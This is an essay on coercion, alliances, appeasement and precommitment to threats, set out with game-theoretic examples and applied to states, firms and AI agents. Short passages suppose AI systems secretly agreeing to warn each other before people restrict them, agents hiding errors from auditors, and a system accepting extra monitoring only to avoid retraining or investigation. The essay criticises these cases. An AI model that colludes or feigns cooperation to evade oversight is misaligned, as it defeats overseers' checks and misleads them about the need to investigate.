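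Secrecy between developers may also affect how safely they work. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* discusses a model of technological races in which development is safest when the leader is far enough ahead to spend resources on safety. Espionage tends to shorten the lead and increase hostility, so even people who don't care which developer wins have a reason to guard secrets. But secrecy may make AI systems more opaque, which could increase the risks. The argument for secrecy also assumes that the leader knows how far ahead it is. If its rivals are equally secretive, it may think they are close behind and hurry anyway.

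Agreements to limit AI would probably face a severe trade-off between transparency and security. Like warships, data centers are large and slow to build, so outsiders can count many of them. More importantly, like aircraft factories, they have both civilian and military uses, since the same chips can run a hospital's software or a military program. Vaynman and Volpe's *Dual Use Deception* describes the general dilemma states face when they want to restrict a technology's military uses without giving up its valuable civilian ones. To see what a data center was being used for, inspectors might need access to the code and weights that its owner most wants to protect.

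Other checks could work like the missile sensor, answering one question and revealing little else. For example, a device might report how much computing power a training run used, without recording the data or the model. This could help verify a limit on large training runs, but not a limit on what a model may do. It would also fail if developers found ways to get the same abilities with much less computing power.

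A firm that has quietly tested a second supplier should usually tell its current supplier before their next negotiation, because the alternative improves the firm's terms only if the current supplier knows about it. The firm should be more discreet about where it keeps its backups and how much ransom its insurance would cover, because criminals could use that information to choose their victims and set their demands.

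An AI agent that plans for the firm should help it keep such secrets from criminals and competitors, but not from courts, tax authorities or regulators with a right to the information. It should also tell its principal what it has hidden and where. Otherwise the principal can't judge its own position, and may give in to a demand it could have refused.

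## Forming alliances before the threat arrives

A target that can't arm in time may be able to rely on an ally. States can sometimes sign a treaty in weeks, while a fleet takes years to build. They usually want the challenger to know about the treaty. But the ally has only promised to help, and once the danger arrives, it decides whether to keep that promise.

### Which side to join

A state balances when it joins others against the stronger or more dangerous party, and bandwagons when it joins that party. *The Origins of Alliances* (Walt, 1987) studied the Middle East between 1955 and 1979 and found that states balanced against threats more often than they bandwagoned. Walt argues that states respond to danger more than to power alone, and that the danger depends on a rival's total power, how close it is, how well it can attack and how aggressive it seems.

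Walt expects a threatened state to be most likely to balance against the threat when it is strong enough to make a difference, allies are available and the outcome of a war is still in doubt. A weak state without these advantages has more reason to give in. Carter (2022) found that weak states facing an external threat form alliances with aggressive neighbors, especially when they have serious trouble at home.

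Schweller (1994), in *Bandwagoning for Profit*, objects that Walt examined only states under threat and treated bandwagoning as a way of giving in. Many states join the stronger side because they want a share of the spoils. Italy declared war on France in 1940 mainly for gain, and Stalin was eager to fight Japan in 1945 for the same reason. Walt also lists this motive, but a study of threatened states can't show how common it is.

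The objection matters mainly for the countries that the target hopes to recruit. If the challenger doesn't threaten them, they may help whichever side offers more. The objection hardly affects the target's own choice, since the target is under threat.

### What an uncertain ally is worth

Suppose that in the base case, a possible ally asks the target for 10 in advance, perhaps as a trade concession. If the ally joins the fight, the target's chance of winning rises from 0.4 to 0.8. The ally joins with probability *a*, and nobody knows whether it will until the fighting starts. The target's overall chance of winning is then 0.4 + 0.4*a*, so a fight is worth 20 + 40*a* to the target and 40 − 40*a* to the challenger.

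As long as *a* is below 1, the challenger still gains by fighting, so it can make a demand that leaves the target with only what a fight would bring. The alliance is therefore worth

0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (20 + 40*a*) − 10 = 50 + 20*a*.

| Chance that the ally comes | Challenger's gain from fighting | What the target keeps if coerced, before paying the 10 | Value to the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 20 | 50 |
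| 0.5 | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| 0.8 | 8 | 52 | 66 |
| 1 | 0 | 100 | 90 |

Waiting is worth 60, so an uncertain ally is better only if *a* exceeds 0.5. A fully reliable ally removes the threat and leaves the target with 90, compared with 75 if the target spends 25 to build the same strength itself.

The large jump at the end depends on the ally only improving the odds. If its arrival also reduced the challenger's payoff by another 20, the challenger's gain from fighting would be 40 − 60*a*, and the threat would disappear once *a* reached two thirds.

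That is close to the historical record. Chiba, Johnson and Leeds (2025), in *What Does it Mean to be a Reliable Ally?*, estimate that over the past two centuries states honored about two thirds of the alliance commitments that a war triggered. If *a* is two thirds and there is no extra cost to the challenger, the alliance is worth about 63, only slightly more than waiting.

The record may understate how reliable allies are, because challengers have reason to pick targets whose allies seem likely to stay away. If four in five alliances were firm, but members of the unreliable ones were twice as likely to be attacked, allies would honor only two thirds of the alliances tested by war.

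An ally could also help by deciding early whether to come. If everyone knew the ally's decision before the demand, the target would keep 100 when the ally was coming and 20 when it wasn't. The alliance would then be worth 50 + 40*a*, or 70 instead of 60 when *a* is 0.5. However, an ally may prefer to keep its promise vague so that the target doesn't pick fights expecting help.

An alliance deters coercers only if they know about it. With a fully reliable ally, a secret alliance is worth 70, compared with 90 for a public one.

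Abandonment is the danger that an ally won't come. In the example, an abandoned target has given up 10 and is left with a fight worth only 20. It would be even worse off if it had neglected its own defenses because it expected help.

The opposite danger is entrapment, in which an ally's quarrel draws a state into a war it would otherwise have avoided. If *a* is two thirds and such a war would mean a loss of 20 for the target, a one-in-six chance of that war cancels the benefit of the alliance.

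Allies can also free-ride, leaving others to pay for a defense that protects everyone. Suppose two countries fear the same challenger, and a joint force costing 25 would raise each one's chance of winning to 0.8. If they split the cost, each gets 87.5. If one pays for everything, it gets 75 and the other gets 100. Each would therefore like the other to pay, but if neither does, each gets 60.

Schweller's objection suggests another reason to pay for an alliance. If the possible ally would otherwise join the challenger for a share of the target's assets, the target's chance of winning might fall to 0.2. A fight would then be worth nothing to the target, the challenger could demand all 100, and waiting would be worth only 50. If the payment of 10 at least keeps the possible ally neutral, any chance of help makes it worthwhile.

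An alliance, like arming, can provoke an early attack. If *v* is again the chance that a coercive challenger notices in time, a fully reliable ally is worth 90 − 40*v*. The target should seek the alliance if *v* is below 0.75, twice the limit for the larger build-up. A treaty that can be signed quickly should also give the challenger less time to notice.

### Whether defense pacts prevent attacks

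In a defense pact, states promise to help one another if attacked. Leeds argued in 2003 that aggressors prefer conflicts they expect to win and usually expect to do worse against several opponents than against one. Pacts should therefore deter attacks. In 2011, Johnson and Leeds found strong evidence that they do.

Much depends on which pacts count. Williams explains in the textbook chapter *Alliances and War* that Johnson and Leeds looked at pairs of states year by year and counted only promises that could affect the possible attacker in each pair. They left out secret pacts and those that would not apply against that attacker. When a pact promised help to only one side, they counted it only for that side.

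Williams ran a simpler test on pairs of states from 1816 to 2014, counting any defense pact, and found no significant effect on attacks against states with allies or on attacks by them. Williams thinks this crude measure probably explains the result. Johnson and Leeds had good reason to count only some pacts, but their finding is therefore evidence only for public promises that clearly cover the challenger.

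Kenwick, Vasquez and Powers (2015), in *Do Alliances Really Deter*, used a different design. They took ten-year periods in which a state might form an alliance in the fifth year, and compared how often conflict occurred before and after. According to Chicago Policy Review's *Do Alliances Actually Make States More Secure?*, they covered all defensive alliances formed between 1816 and 2000. Before 1945, new alliances were associated with more military disputes and wars. After 1945, they were associated with fewer disputes but not with fewer wars.

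States often look for allies when danger is growing, which makes the effect of an alliance hard to measure. Suppose the yearly chance of a dispute would have risen from 5% to 12% without a pact, and the pact holds it at 9%. The pact has prevented a quarter of the disputes that would otherwise have occurred, but a comparison of the years before and after shows an increase. Kenwick and colleagues tried to correct for this but accept that they did not fully succeed, so they don't claim that the alliances caused the conflicts.

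In their reply, *Theory, data, and deterrence*, Leeds and Johnson (2017) showed that their result survives many of the design changes. They argue that the one change that matters may suit a test of whether alliances are a step towards war, but doesn't suit a test of deterrence.

Morrow (2017), in *When Do Defensive Alliances Provoke Rather than Deter?*, used a formal model to argue that both sides of the debate had included cases that don't belong in the comparison. A reanalysis of both datasets suggested that alliances deter when the potential attacker and the target have a recent history of conflict or alliances, and provoke only when they don't. This makes sense for the base case, because an open enemy learns little about the target's attitude from a new alliance, while a neighbor that might have been peaceful may conclude that the target is preparing to fight it.

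In *Alliances and Conflict, or Conflict and Alliances?*, Campbell (2019) used a single model to estimate both who forms alliances and who starts disputes. The model allowed for factors that could influence both but that researchers can't observe directly, such as a challenger's intentions and an ally's reliability. After accounting for these factors, Campbell found that alliances neither deterred nor provoked aggression.

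This approach needs something that affects whether a state finds allies but has no other influence on conflict, which is hard to find. Civil conflict, for example, may lead a state to look for allies, but the instability may also attract an attacker. An average effect of zero could also mean that some alliances deter attacks and others provoke them, as Morrow suggests. A target therefore shouldn't assume that a treaty will protect it, but it has more reason to expect protection if the treaty is public, covers a known rival and comes from an ally with its own reasons to fight.

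### Allies who hold a target back

Fang, Johnson and Leeds (2014) argued that an ally can also prevent a war by persuading the target to give in. As Campbell describes their argument, the ally may be able to signal that it will not intervene if the target refuses a demand.

Suppose the fully reliable ally in the example will help only if the challenger demands more than 40. The challenger then demands exactly 40. The target would have to fight alone if it refused, so it accepts and keeps 60. The alliance is worth 70 instead of 90, which is still better than waiting. No war happens in either case, so we can't tell from statistics on attacks alone how much a target gave up to avoid one.

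*Alliance Reliability and Dispute Escalation* found a related effect in disputes that challengers started against members of defensive alliances. It used recent shifts in military strength as a sign that challengers had changed their estimates of an ally's reliability. Less reliable allies were worse at preventing disputes, but the disputes were less likely to escalate, since a target that doubts its ally has more reason to settle.

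Strong states seem able to limit entrapment. Beckley (2015), in *The Myth of Entangling Alliances*, found that alliances drew the United States into far fewer conflicts over several decades than many observers assume. A weaker ally is less able to refuse to join its partner's conflicts, but it may be able to calm them. Peh, Park and Paik (2026) examine how South Korea worked to manage tensions between the United States and North Korea during the nuclear crises of 1993–94, 2002–05 and 2017–18. South Korea would have suffered heavily in a war, so it had reason to restrain the ally protecting it.

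### Middle powers and the leading AI states

Middle powers are countries that have large economies and some influence abroad but can't match the leading states. In AI, they face two countries that control most of the computing power behind the best models. They can align with one of them, stay out, or form their own coalition.

*A Game-Theoretic Model of Superpowers Competing for a Sphere of Influence* (Kikuchi and Liu, 2023) models the first two choices, though not for AI in particular. Two superpowers each offer a club, such as a payment system, and small countries join one or neither. A country gains more from a club if the club's rules are close to its preferences and it depends heavily on the superpower. Members share the cost, so each new member makes the club cheaper for the rest and may attract others. A superpower may therefore choose rules it likes less to win members.

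Only superpowers can found a club in the model, but the same logic applies to a coalition of middle powers. Suppose three countries consider a shared computing center that costs 96 and would be worth 50, 40 and 34 to them. If they share the cost equally, each pays 32 and all three gain. The center would not be worth building for only two of them, because its combined value to any pair is at most 90.

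However, the coalition is fragile because the third country gains only 2. An AI leader could break up the project by offering that country slightly more, such as better access to models or chips. The other two can prevent this by paying a larger share of the costs. Together the three gain 28, so they could give the third country up to that much and force the AI leader to offer more. A coalition that divides costs according to what each member gains is therefore harder to break up than one that divides them equally.

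Sharing computing power also reduces dependence, but a promise to retaliate together if an AI leader cuts off one member would be closer to a defense pact. The Netherlands, for example, could restrict exports of the machines that make the most advanced chips. The country that controls such a critical input would bear much of the burden and risk of retaliating, so its partners might have to compensate it in advance to make its promise believable.

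Many middle powers also rely on the United States for military protection. They can't easily balance against it over AI, because they could lose that protection, which they need more than access to models. The statistics on defense pacts are of limited use to them because those pacts cover military attacks by states outside the alliance.

### Pacts between AI agents

AI agents could also help firms find allies. Suppose two manufacturers expect the same supplier to threaten them with higher prices, and their agents negotiate a pact to share stocks if the supplier cuts either of them off. This pact might be easier to verify than a treaty between states, because a firm could let its partner test its agent and read the agent's instructions, whereas a state can't inspect its ally's intentions. In the running example, raising *a* from two thirds to 1 is worth almost 27, so good verification could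 be valuable even if it were expensive.

But a test shows only how the agent behaves now. Its owner could later change its instructions or overrule it. The firms that own the agents therefore have to make the promise themselves, and any mechanism that makes an agent's promise more credible must also limit what its owner can do.

This would be an open alliance between principals. Both firms would know the terms, and each could tell its agent to withdraw. The firms would still have to obey competition law, which may forbid the pact if they are rivals and use it to fix prices.

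Agents collude against their principals when they make agreements that the principals don't know about or haven't authorized. Two purchasing agents might hide each other's mistakes from their firms' auditors, or several AI systems might agree to warn one another before people restrict any of them. The second agreement resembles balancing only if the systems wrongly treat the people responsible for them as a challenger. It would also be dangerous because people often use one AI system to check another, and the check fails if the two collude.

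An agent should show its principal any agreement it makes with another agent. It should refuse any agreement that has to stay hidden from either agent's principal, and report the proposal.

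## Conceding before the demand is made

A target that can't win a fight or find a reliable ally may try to remove the challenger's reason for making a threat. It can hand over a disputed island, cut a price or drop a claim before anyone demands it. Political scientists call this appeasement, which means conceding something in the hope of avoiding a conflict. The word has had a bad reputation since Britain and France let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia in 1938 and war followed a year later.

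### The case against appeasement

Critics say that a concession reveals the target's weakness, strengthens the challenger and invites the next demand. Treisman (2004), in *Rational Appeasement*, finds early versions of the argument in Thucydides and Machiavelli. In Thucydides, Pericles warns the Athenians that if they accept Sparta's ultimatum, they will immediately face a bigger one. Machiavelli adds that a ruler who yields also loses the respect of his friends.

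Economists later explained the point about weakness using a chain store with shops in many towns. A rival may open in any of them, and a price war costs the store more than sharing the town would. But if the store shares the first town, every other rival learns that it won't fight. As long as rivals think the store might prefer a price war to sharing, even a store that would rather share may fight early to keep the others away. By the same reasoning, a state that yields once can expect challenges from others who saw it yield.

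### What an early concession is worth

Suppose the target in the base case gives the other party 25 of its 100 before any demand. If that is all the other party wants, the target keeps 75, compared with the 60 it can expect from waiting. But a coercive challenger may return with probability *r*. By then the concession has reduced the target's chance of winning from 0.4 to 0.3, so a fight over the remaining 75 is worth only 0.3 × 75 − 20 = 2.5 to it, and the challenger can demand the rest. The concession is therefore worth

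0.5 × 75 + 0.5 × (75(1 − *r*) + 2.5*r*) = 75 − 36.25*r*.

It beats waiting as long as *r* is below about 0.41.

| Chance that a coercive challenger returns | Value if the odds stay at 0.4 | Value if the odds fall to 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75 | 75 |
| 0.25 | 66.9 | 65.9 |
| 0.5 | 58.8 | 56.9 |
| 1 | 42.5 | 38.8 |

Most of the damage comes from the challenger's return. The loss of strength matters much less here. Even if the odds stayed at 0.4, the limit on *r* would rise only to 0.46. A challenger that always takes as much as it can, as in the base case, is certain to return, so conceding to it is a serious mistake. Early concessions make sense only with a challenger that may want something specific.

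The comparison also assumes that a challenger who would settle for 25 today would otherwise demand 80 later. If the challenger would ask for 25 in either case, waiting is worth 87.5 − 27.5*r*, which is always better than conceding early, because the target gives up the 25 only if a neighbor asks for it.

A target that concedes early therefore needs some reason to think conceding later will be worse. A challenger may want more once it has paid for an army or promised its voters a victory. A threat can also make it harder for the target to give in. *Coercion and Provocation* notes that threats often seem to increase a target's resolve, and offers an explanation based on reputation and honor. A government that gives up an island in quiet talks can call it a settlement, but after an ultimatum its voters may not allow it to give up anything.

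### How much the concession changes the odds

Concessions usually strengthen the challenger, but the consequences depend on how much. In each period of Fearon's 1996 model, the challenger proposes a division of territory, and the target either accepts it or fights a war that eliminates one side. The odds in that war depend on how much territory each side held in the previous period, so a concession improves the challenger's odds only from the next period on.

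The challenger does best by demanding the most that the target would give up without a fight. That amount is small, because the target loses future bargaining power along with the land. But it is often more than zero, since nobody can credibly threaten a war over a small enough piece. Schelling called taking land in such small pieces "salami tactics".

Suppose a war would cost the target 5% of what all the territory will ever be worth to it, and both sides value next period's income at 90% of this period's. If territory had no effect on the odds of winning a war, the challenger could take an extra 5% once and would then have to stop. If each side's chance of winning equals its share of the territory, the challenger can take only 0.5% each period, but it can keep doing so until it owns everything, which takes 100 periods from an even split.

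Fearon's formulas give very different results when the odds are less or more sensitive to territory:

| Chance of winning for a side with 60% of the territory | Where repeated demands lead |
|---|---|
| 55% | The challenger ends up with 60% from almost any starting point |
| 60% | The challenger takes everything |
| 70% | The challenger takes everything if it starts with more than 45%, and loses nearly everything if it starts with less |

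When the odds of winning a war are least sensitive to how much territory each side holds, a target left with 30% of the territory still has a 40% chance of winning. After subtracting the losses from fighting, a war is worth 35% of the territory to the target, so it would rather fight than keep its 30%, and the challenger must give some land back. When the odds are most sensitive, the same target has only a 10% chance of winning and has to keep conceding territory.

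The result for 60% depends on the challenger making all the offers. Fearon shows that the other two patterns hold under almost any bargaining rules, although in the most sensitive case the two sides must start out clearly unequal.

These gradual paths avoid war because the challenger can always find a slice small enough for the target to accept. That fails when even a small concession shifts the odds sharply, as losing a river line or high ground such as the Golan Heights can. Suppose the challenger in the base case demands only 10 of the target's 100, but the 10 includes the target's one defensible mountain pass, and losing the pass would cut its chance of winning from 0.4 to 0.1. Fighting over the remaining 90 would then be worth less than nothing to the target, so the challenger could demand all of it. The target does better by fighting at once for an expected 20. The commitment problem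 arises again here because the challenger can't bind itself to stop after taking the pass.

The territory that Czechoslovakia gave up in 1938 was unusually bad to concede because it contained the country's border fortifications. A target choosing what to offer should therefore consider how the challenger could use each possible concession. For example, fishing rights may be much safer to give away than a hill above the capital, even if they are worth more.

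### When the challenger's aims are unclear

The target usually doesn't know whether the challenger will stop. Powell (1996), in *Uncertainty, Shifting Power, and Appeasement*, models this problem with Britain in the 1930s in mind. A declining state faces a rising one whose aims may be limited or unlimited. It would rather appease a rival with limited aims but fight one with unlimited aims. Standing firm early lets it fight from a stronger position but makes an unnecessary war more likely. Powell finds that the declining state generally makes a series of concessions.

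The running example suggests why. Suppose the target has to choose between giving up 25 and fighting now, which is worth 20 to it. If it concedes, it keeps 75 when the challenger's aims are limited and 2.5 when they aren't. It should concede unless it thinks the chance that the aims are unlimited is above 0.76.

Suppose the challenger then demands another 25. Fighting is now worth only 2.5 to the target, while conceding leaves it with 50 if the challenger stops and with nothing if the challenger doesn't. The target should now fight only if it is more than 95% sure that the challenger's aims are unlimited. The second demand is a good reason for suspicion, but the target has become so weak that it needs far more evidence before fighting makes sense. Each concession can be reasonable when the target makes it, even if the series leaves the target worse off than fighting at the start would have.

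A target could try to learn more by conceding in small pieces and watching what the challenger does. But a hostile rising state has good reason to seem satisfied until it is strong. *The Uncertainty of Decline*, a dissertation from the University of Virginia, argues that a rising state's cooperation can still be a credible sign of its later aims under some conditions, and that a declining state can act to draw out such signs. A useful test is one that a hostile challenger could pass only by setting back its own plans. If the target hands over one island and the challenger then dismantles the base it would need to take the next one, the target has some evidence that the challenger doesn't plan to take it.

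### Conceding in one place to hold another

The chain-store argument leaves out the fact that fighting uses up resources. Treisman adds this to the model and finds that conceding to one challenger can be the best way to deter another.

Suppose an empire has two provinces, and each owes it 30. If a province refuses, the empire can fight, which costs each side 20. A strong empire wins and collects the 30, and a weak one collects nothing. After one war, even a strong empire is so worn down that it could collect only 15 from a second war.

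If the empire fights the first province, the second can safely refuse to pay, because the empire would have to spend 20 to collect 15. A strong empire then ends up with 30 − 20 = 10. If it lets the first province go, it still has the strength to fight the second at a profit of 10. If the second province thinks the empire has a 70% chance of being strong, it expects to lose 0.7 × 50 = 35 by refusing, so it pays the 30. A strong empire therefore gets 30 by conceding to the first province instead of 10 by fighting it, and a weak empire can also concede and collect 30.

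When strong and weak states would both concede, observers can't tell from a concession whether a state is weak. Treisman concludes that observers should learn little from a state's behavior in one dispute about how it will behave in another where the stakes or the costs of fighting are very different. The argument works only if fighting is expensive. A company with hundreds of small markets could fight many price wars without running short of money, so the original chain-store reasoning may suit it better.

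Treisman's main example is Britain. In 1895 the United States intervened in a border dispute between Venezuela and British Guiana, and Britain agreed to arbitration. It later also gave way over a Central American canal and the Alaskan border. British leaders worried more about France and Russia than about the United States, and the Boer War occupied 300,000 British troops at its height. The retreat over Venezuela doesn't seem to have encouraged France. When French and British expeditions met at Fashoda in Sudan in 1898, the Royal Navy mobilized and France backed down.

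Spain took the opposite approach under Philip IV. Its ministers believed that losing one possession would lead to losing the rest, and one wrote when money was short that "it is more important to preserve reputation". Spain fought in Bohemia, Italy and the Netherlands, but this didn't deter the Dutch. While Spain was fighting in Italy, its spending on forces in the Netherlands fell from 39 million florins in 1621–25 to 29 million in 1626–30. The Dutch captured the Spanish treasure fleet in 1628 and then took towns in the Rhineland and part of Brazil. By 1640 Catalonia and Portugal were in revolt.

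Treisman offers these cases as illustrations, not as tests of the model. Britain may have been lucky that its challenger, the United States, had limited aims in these disputes, and Spain also suffered from plague, drought and economic depression. But Spain's case shows that a willingness to fight everywhere can attract challengers who notice that the army is busy elsewhere.

A concession made to save resources helps only if the state then uses what it saved. In 1934 Neville Chamberlain proposed that Britain spend less on defending the empire and build an air force that could deter Germany. He suggested giving up the defense of the naval base at Singapore. The cabinet refused, so Britain continued to spread its forces across the world while Germany rearmed.

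### Why strong challengers often fail

Conceding early makes the most sense if the target would have to give in anyway. The record of explicit threats suggests that targets often wouldn't have to. *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* (Sechser, 2011) collects 210 cases in which a state demanded a change from another state and threatened force if that state refused.

| Cases | Number | Full compliance |
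|---|---|---|
| All threats | 210 | 41% |
| Challenger spent more on its military than the target | 163 | 36% |
| Challenger did not spend more | 47 | 60% |
| Only the challenger had nuclear weapons | 33 | 18% |
| Challenger had no such nuclear advantage | 177 | 46% |

Stronger challengers did worse. Half of the threats that came with troop movements or similar shows of force succeeded, compared with one in eight of the rest. A target that concedes in response to angry speeches alone may be giving up something it could have kept.

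These rates depend heavily on what counts as a threat and as a success. Sechser counts partial compliance as failure, even if the challenger got most of what it wanted. He leaves out wars that began without a demand and cases where a state seized something and then warned others not to take it back. An older collection treated every war between states as a failed threat, which made threats look less effective than they were. But Sechser does include threats that the challenger may have wanted to fail. For example, some observers think the United States would have invaded Iraq in 2003 whatever Iraq answered.

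In *When Do Threats Work?*, the introduction to *The Art of Coercion*, Pauly cites estimates that American threats succeeded 18%, 29% or 31% of the time, depending on how they are counted. Deterrent threats seem to do better, with estimates of 50% and 59% for threats made to protect another state. But states choose when to threaten, and a weak state may do so only when it is nearly sure of success, so none of these figures is the chance that a given threat will work. Like the record of nuclear threats, the data also leave out targets that concede before any threat.

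*Goliath's Curse* (Sechser 2010) attributes the failures of strong challengers to the reputation that a target loses by giving in. A challenger could make up for this loss by demanding less or offering something in return. In the base case with a second dispute, for example, it would ask for 75 instead of 80. Sechser argues that strong challengers tend to underestimate the loss and so offer too little. In a separate model, Sechser finds that military power also tempts challengers to make larger and riskier demands.

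Both arguments draw on the Soviet threats against Finland in 1939. Stalin wanted a naval base, several islands and a new border farther from Leningrad. His negotiators pointed to individual islands on a map and asked whether Finland might give them up. Stalin moderated some demands but didn't believe Finland would dare to fight. The war that followed killed perhaps 127,000 Soviet soldiers, and Finland lost more land than Stalin had first asked for. Even so, it is hard to say that Finland should have yielded, because Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania accepted Soviet bases that autumn and the Soviet Union annexed all three the next year.

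Cebul and colleagues offer a simpler explanation for such refusals. A target may refuse because it expects more demands whatever it does, rather than to look tough. If Sechser is right, a target that concedes early loses a reputation that could have prevented later demands. If Cebul and colleagues are right, the target has no such protection to lose and should consider instead whether the challenger has kept past agreements.

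They tested their account in March 2018 with a survey of 1,028 Americans. Respondents read about a crisis set in 2025, in which China demands that the United States recognize its claim to islands that Japan administers. Some read that China had military superiority in the region, and others that the United States did. Some also read that China had kept an earlier agreement to share other islands with Vietnam, and the rest that it had pressed Vietnam for more.

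Chinese superiority raised the credibility of China's threat by about 0.4 points on a five-point scale and lowered the credibility of its assurance by about 0.2. A record of restraint raised the credibility of the assurance by about 0.3, had no clear effect on the credibility of the threat, and made respondents about 13% less willing to resist. Strong challengers can therefore make their assurances more credible without weakening their threats, which is one argument for restraint by a state that leads in AI.

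On balance, greater Chinese power made respondents less willing to resist, the opposite of the pattern in Sechser's data. One reason may be that the typical respondent saw a roughly even chance that China would carry out its threat, so more power could make the threat much more believable. More power would add less credibility when the United States threatens a small country that already believes it. The respondents were also ordinary citizens deciding about another country's islands, and leaders might fight harder for their own territory.

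### Getting something in return

Pauly calls the tension between credible threats and credible assurances the assurance dilemma. A challenger may punish a compliant target because it has other unmet demands, because it can't control its partners, or because the concession reveals something new to punish.

South Africa saw little point in giving up its nuclear program in the 1980s because it expected sanctions over apartheid to continue. Iraq admitted only what it thought inspectors already knew about its banned weapons programs. Its leaders came to believe that the sanctions would stay whatever they did, and Saddam Hussein told his advisers that Iraq could have sanctions with or without inspectors.

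Libya gave up its nuclear program in 2003 after the United States and Britain worked to reassure it. They excluded officials and others who might have wrecked the deal, and shared intelligence to show Libya that they already knew most of what it could confess. Pauly argues that threats alone would not have been enough, because the invasion of Iraq made Muammar Qaddafi more afraid that the two countries would disarm him and attack anyway. Eight years later, despite these assurances, American and British air power helped to overthrow him.

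A target that concedes before any demand doesn't get even this much, because nobody has promised it anything. It can improve its position by treating the concession as a trade, for example by handing over an island in exchange for a border treaty, or by paying over several years and stopping if the challenger asks for more. Like the oil companies' slow investments, staged payments give the challenger something to lose. They protect the target only if the early payments don't leave it too weak to refuse the later ones.

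### Concessions by AI agents

An AI agent negotiating for a firm may see a chance to avoid trouble by conceding early, for instance by offering a large customer a discount before the customer threatens to leave. The agent should first check whether the customer has any reason to leave, since otherwise the discount is wasted. It should also avoid concessions that make the next demand harder to refuse. For example, a one-year discount is easier to take back than a right to inspect the firm's costs.

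Reputation may be a bigger problem for AI agents than for states. Observers can't infer much about Britain's behavior at Fashoda from its behavior over Venezuela, because what Britain stood to gain or lose was different. But thousands of firms may use copies of the same model in similar negotiations. Someone who discovers what one copy gives up under pressure can try the same approach on the others, and can easily rehearse it on a copy of their own. So a developer has reason to worry about concessions even when each one makes sense for the firm making it.

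The firm should limit what its agent may give away without approval, particularly when the firm can't get it back. The agent should report each concession and what it expects in return, so that the firm can notice a series of small losses. Salami tactics would work especially well against an agent that judged every demand separately and kept no record of the total.

An AI system that expects people to restrict it might also offer small concessions, such as accepting extra monitoring in the hope of avoiding retraining. The system's access is not its own to bargain with, so this would not be appeasement. If the system cooperated only to keep people from investigating further, its good behavior would also mislead them about whether they needed to investigate.

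## Deciding in advance how to answer threats

A target can also prepare by deciding how it will answer a demand before anyone makes one. Some governments announce that they never pay ransoms, hoping that kidnappers will leave their citizens alone. Kidnappers who want only money have no reason to take hostages if they believe the announcement. But the government has to keep refusing even when a hostage could die as a result, and the policy doesn't deter someone who gains from harming hostages even without a ransom.

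### What the challenger gains by carrying out a threat

Ellsberg (1968), in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, describes a threat as a game in which the victim resists or complies and the threatener then punishes or accepts. Punishing usually leaves the threatener worse off, so the victim has reason to doubt the threat. Ellsberg lists four ways to overcome this doubt. Threateners can bind themselves irrevocably, stake something they will lose if they back down, leave the victim unsure what a rational threatener would do, or seem irrational.

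The challenger in the base case needs none of these, because it expects to gain 40 by fighting and nothing by leaving the target alone. If it knows that the target refuses every demand, it fights, and the target gets 20. The target would keep at least as much by accepting the usual demand of 80, so its policy causes a war without leaving it better off.

A more moderate policy could still improve the target's terms. The challenger prefers any settlement above 40 to a fight, so if the target could bind itself to refuse any demand above 45, the challenger would demand 45 and the target would keep 55. But no refusal policy can push the demand below 40.

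Now suppose that the challenger can't take the assets by force but can burn them all, losing 20 itself and gaining nothing. It demands 80 and threatens to burn everything if the target refuses. A target that believes the threat does better by complying, since it keeps 20 instead of nothing. But if the challenger had known that the target would refuse, it could only have lost by making the threat, and the target would have kept all 100.

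To tell these cases apart, the target can ask what the other party would do if it knew it couldn't change the target's mind. A bank repossesses a house because it wants its money back, so a homeowner can't stop it by ignoring its letters. A commenter on the online essay *how to give in to threats without incentivizing them* makes this point. Some threats are harder to classify. A criminal who has stolen a company's files may publish them only to punish a refusal, but may also be able to sell them.

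In a single encounter between fully rational parties, the threatener would not carry out a threat after a refusal if doing so left it worse off, so the target should not believe such a threat. The Effective Altruism Foundation's research agenda on conflict between AI systems gives several reasons why these threats may still work. The threatener may face similar targets again, or may have committed itself beforehand to carrying out the threat. People also punish unfair treatment even when doing so leaves them worse off, and AI systems that learn from people might do the same.

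### Yielding some of the time

A target that always refuses will lose everything if the challenger burns the assets anyway. It could limit this loss by yielding now and then, but rarely enough that threats still don't pay. Suppose it yields with probability *y*. The challenger gains the demand *D* if the target yields and pays the cost *c* of carrying out the threat if it doesn't, so the threat is worth *yD* − (1 − *y*)*c*. It isn't profitable as long as

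*y* ≤ *c*/(*D* + *c*).

If the challenger demands 80 and loses 20 when the target refuses, it breaks even when the target yields with probability 0.2. The target should therefore yield slightly less often than that.

| Demand | Highest safe chance of yielding | What the target keeps on average if threatened anyway |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.8 | 76 |
| 20 | 0.5 | 40 |
| 80 | 0.2 | 4 |

Partial refusal therefore helps most with small demands. It helps little when carrying out the threat costs the challenger little. If burning the assets cost the challenger only 1, the target could yield to a demand for 80 with a probability of only about 0.01. Bluffing also lowers the limit on how often the target can yield. If the challenger carries out only half of the threats that targets refuse, its expected cost from a refusal halves and the limit falls from 0.2 to 0.11.

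The essay on giving in to threats credits the idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who applied it to dividing money. One player proposes how to split $10, and neither gets anything if the other rejects the split. A player who thinks $5 each is fair could accept an offer of $4 with a probability just under 5/6. The proposer, who gets $6 if the offer is accepted, then makes just under $5 on average and would have done better by offering an even split.

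The essay also covers Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. In its example, a driver who never swerves gets 5 if the other one does and loses 100 in a crash, while a fair agreement would give each driver 2. The other driver can swerve 97% of the time and still make never swerving worse than the fair agreement, because it then gives an average of 0.97 × 5 − 0.03 × 100 = 1.85.

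The target's refusal has to be final, or the challenger can gain by making an unfair demand first. In the $10 game, a proposer who could try again might demand $9, get it about half the time, and otherwise settle for $5, for an average of about $7. But a target that never reopens talks will miss honest offers from people whose circumstances have changed. The target also needs to know what the challenger stands to gain and lose. If it knows nothing about either, the essay recommends refusing outright.

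A more basic objection is that the challenger can reason in the same way. The target wants a policy that it will follow whatever the challenger does, so that the challenger has to adapt. But the challenger may commit to carrying out its threats before it learns the target's policy, so that the target has to adapt instead. The essay's answer is that the target should ignore who committed first, since yielding to early commitments encourages more of them. This makes sense if challengers predict the target's policy before they commit, but it doesn't help against a challenger that never considered the policy or misjudged it.

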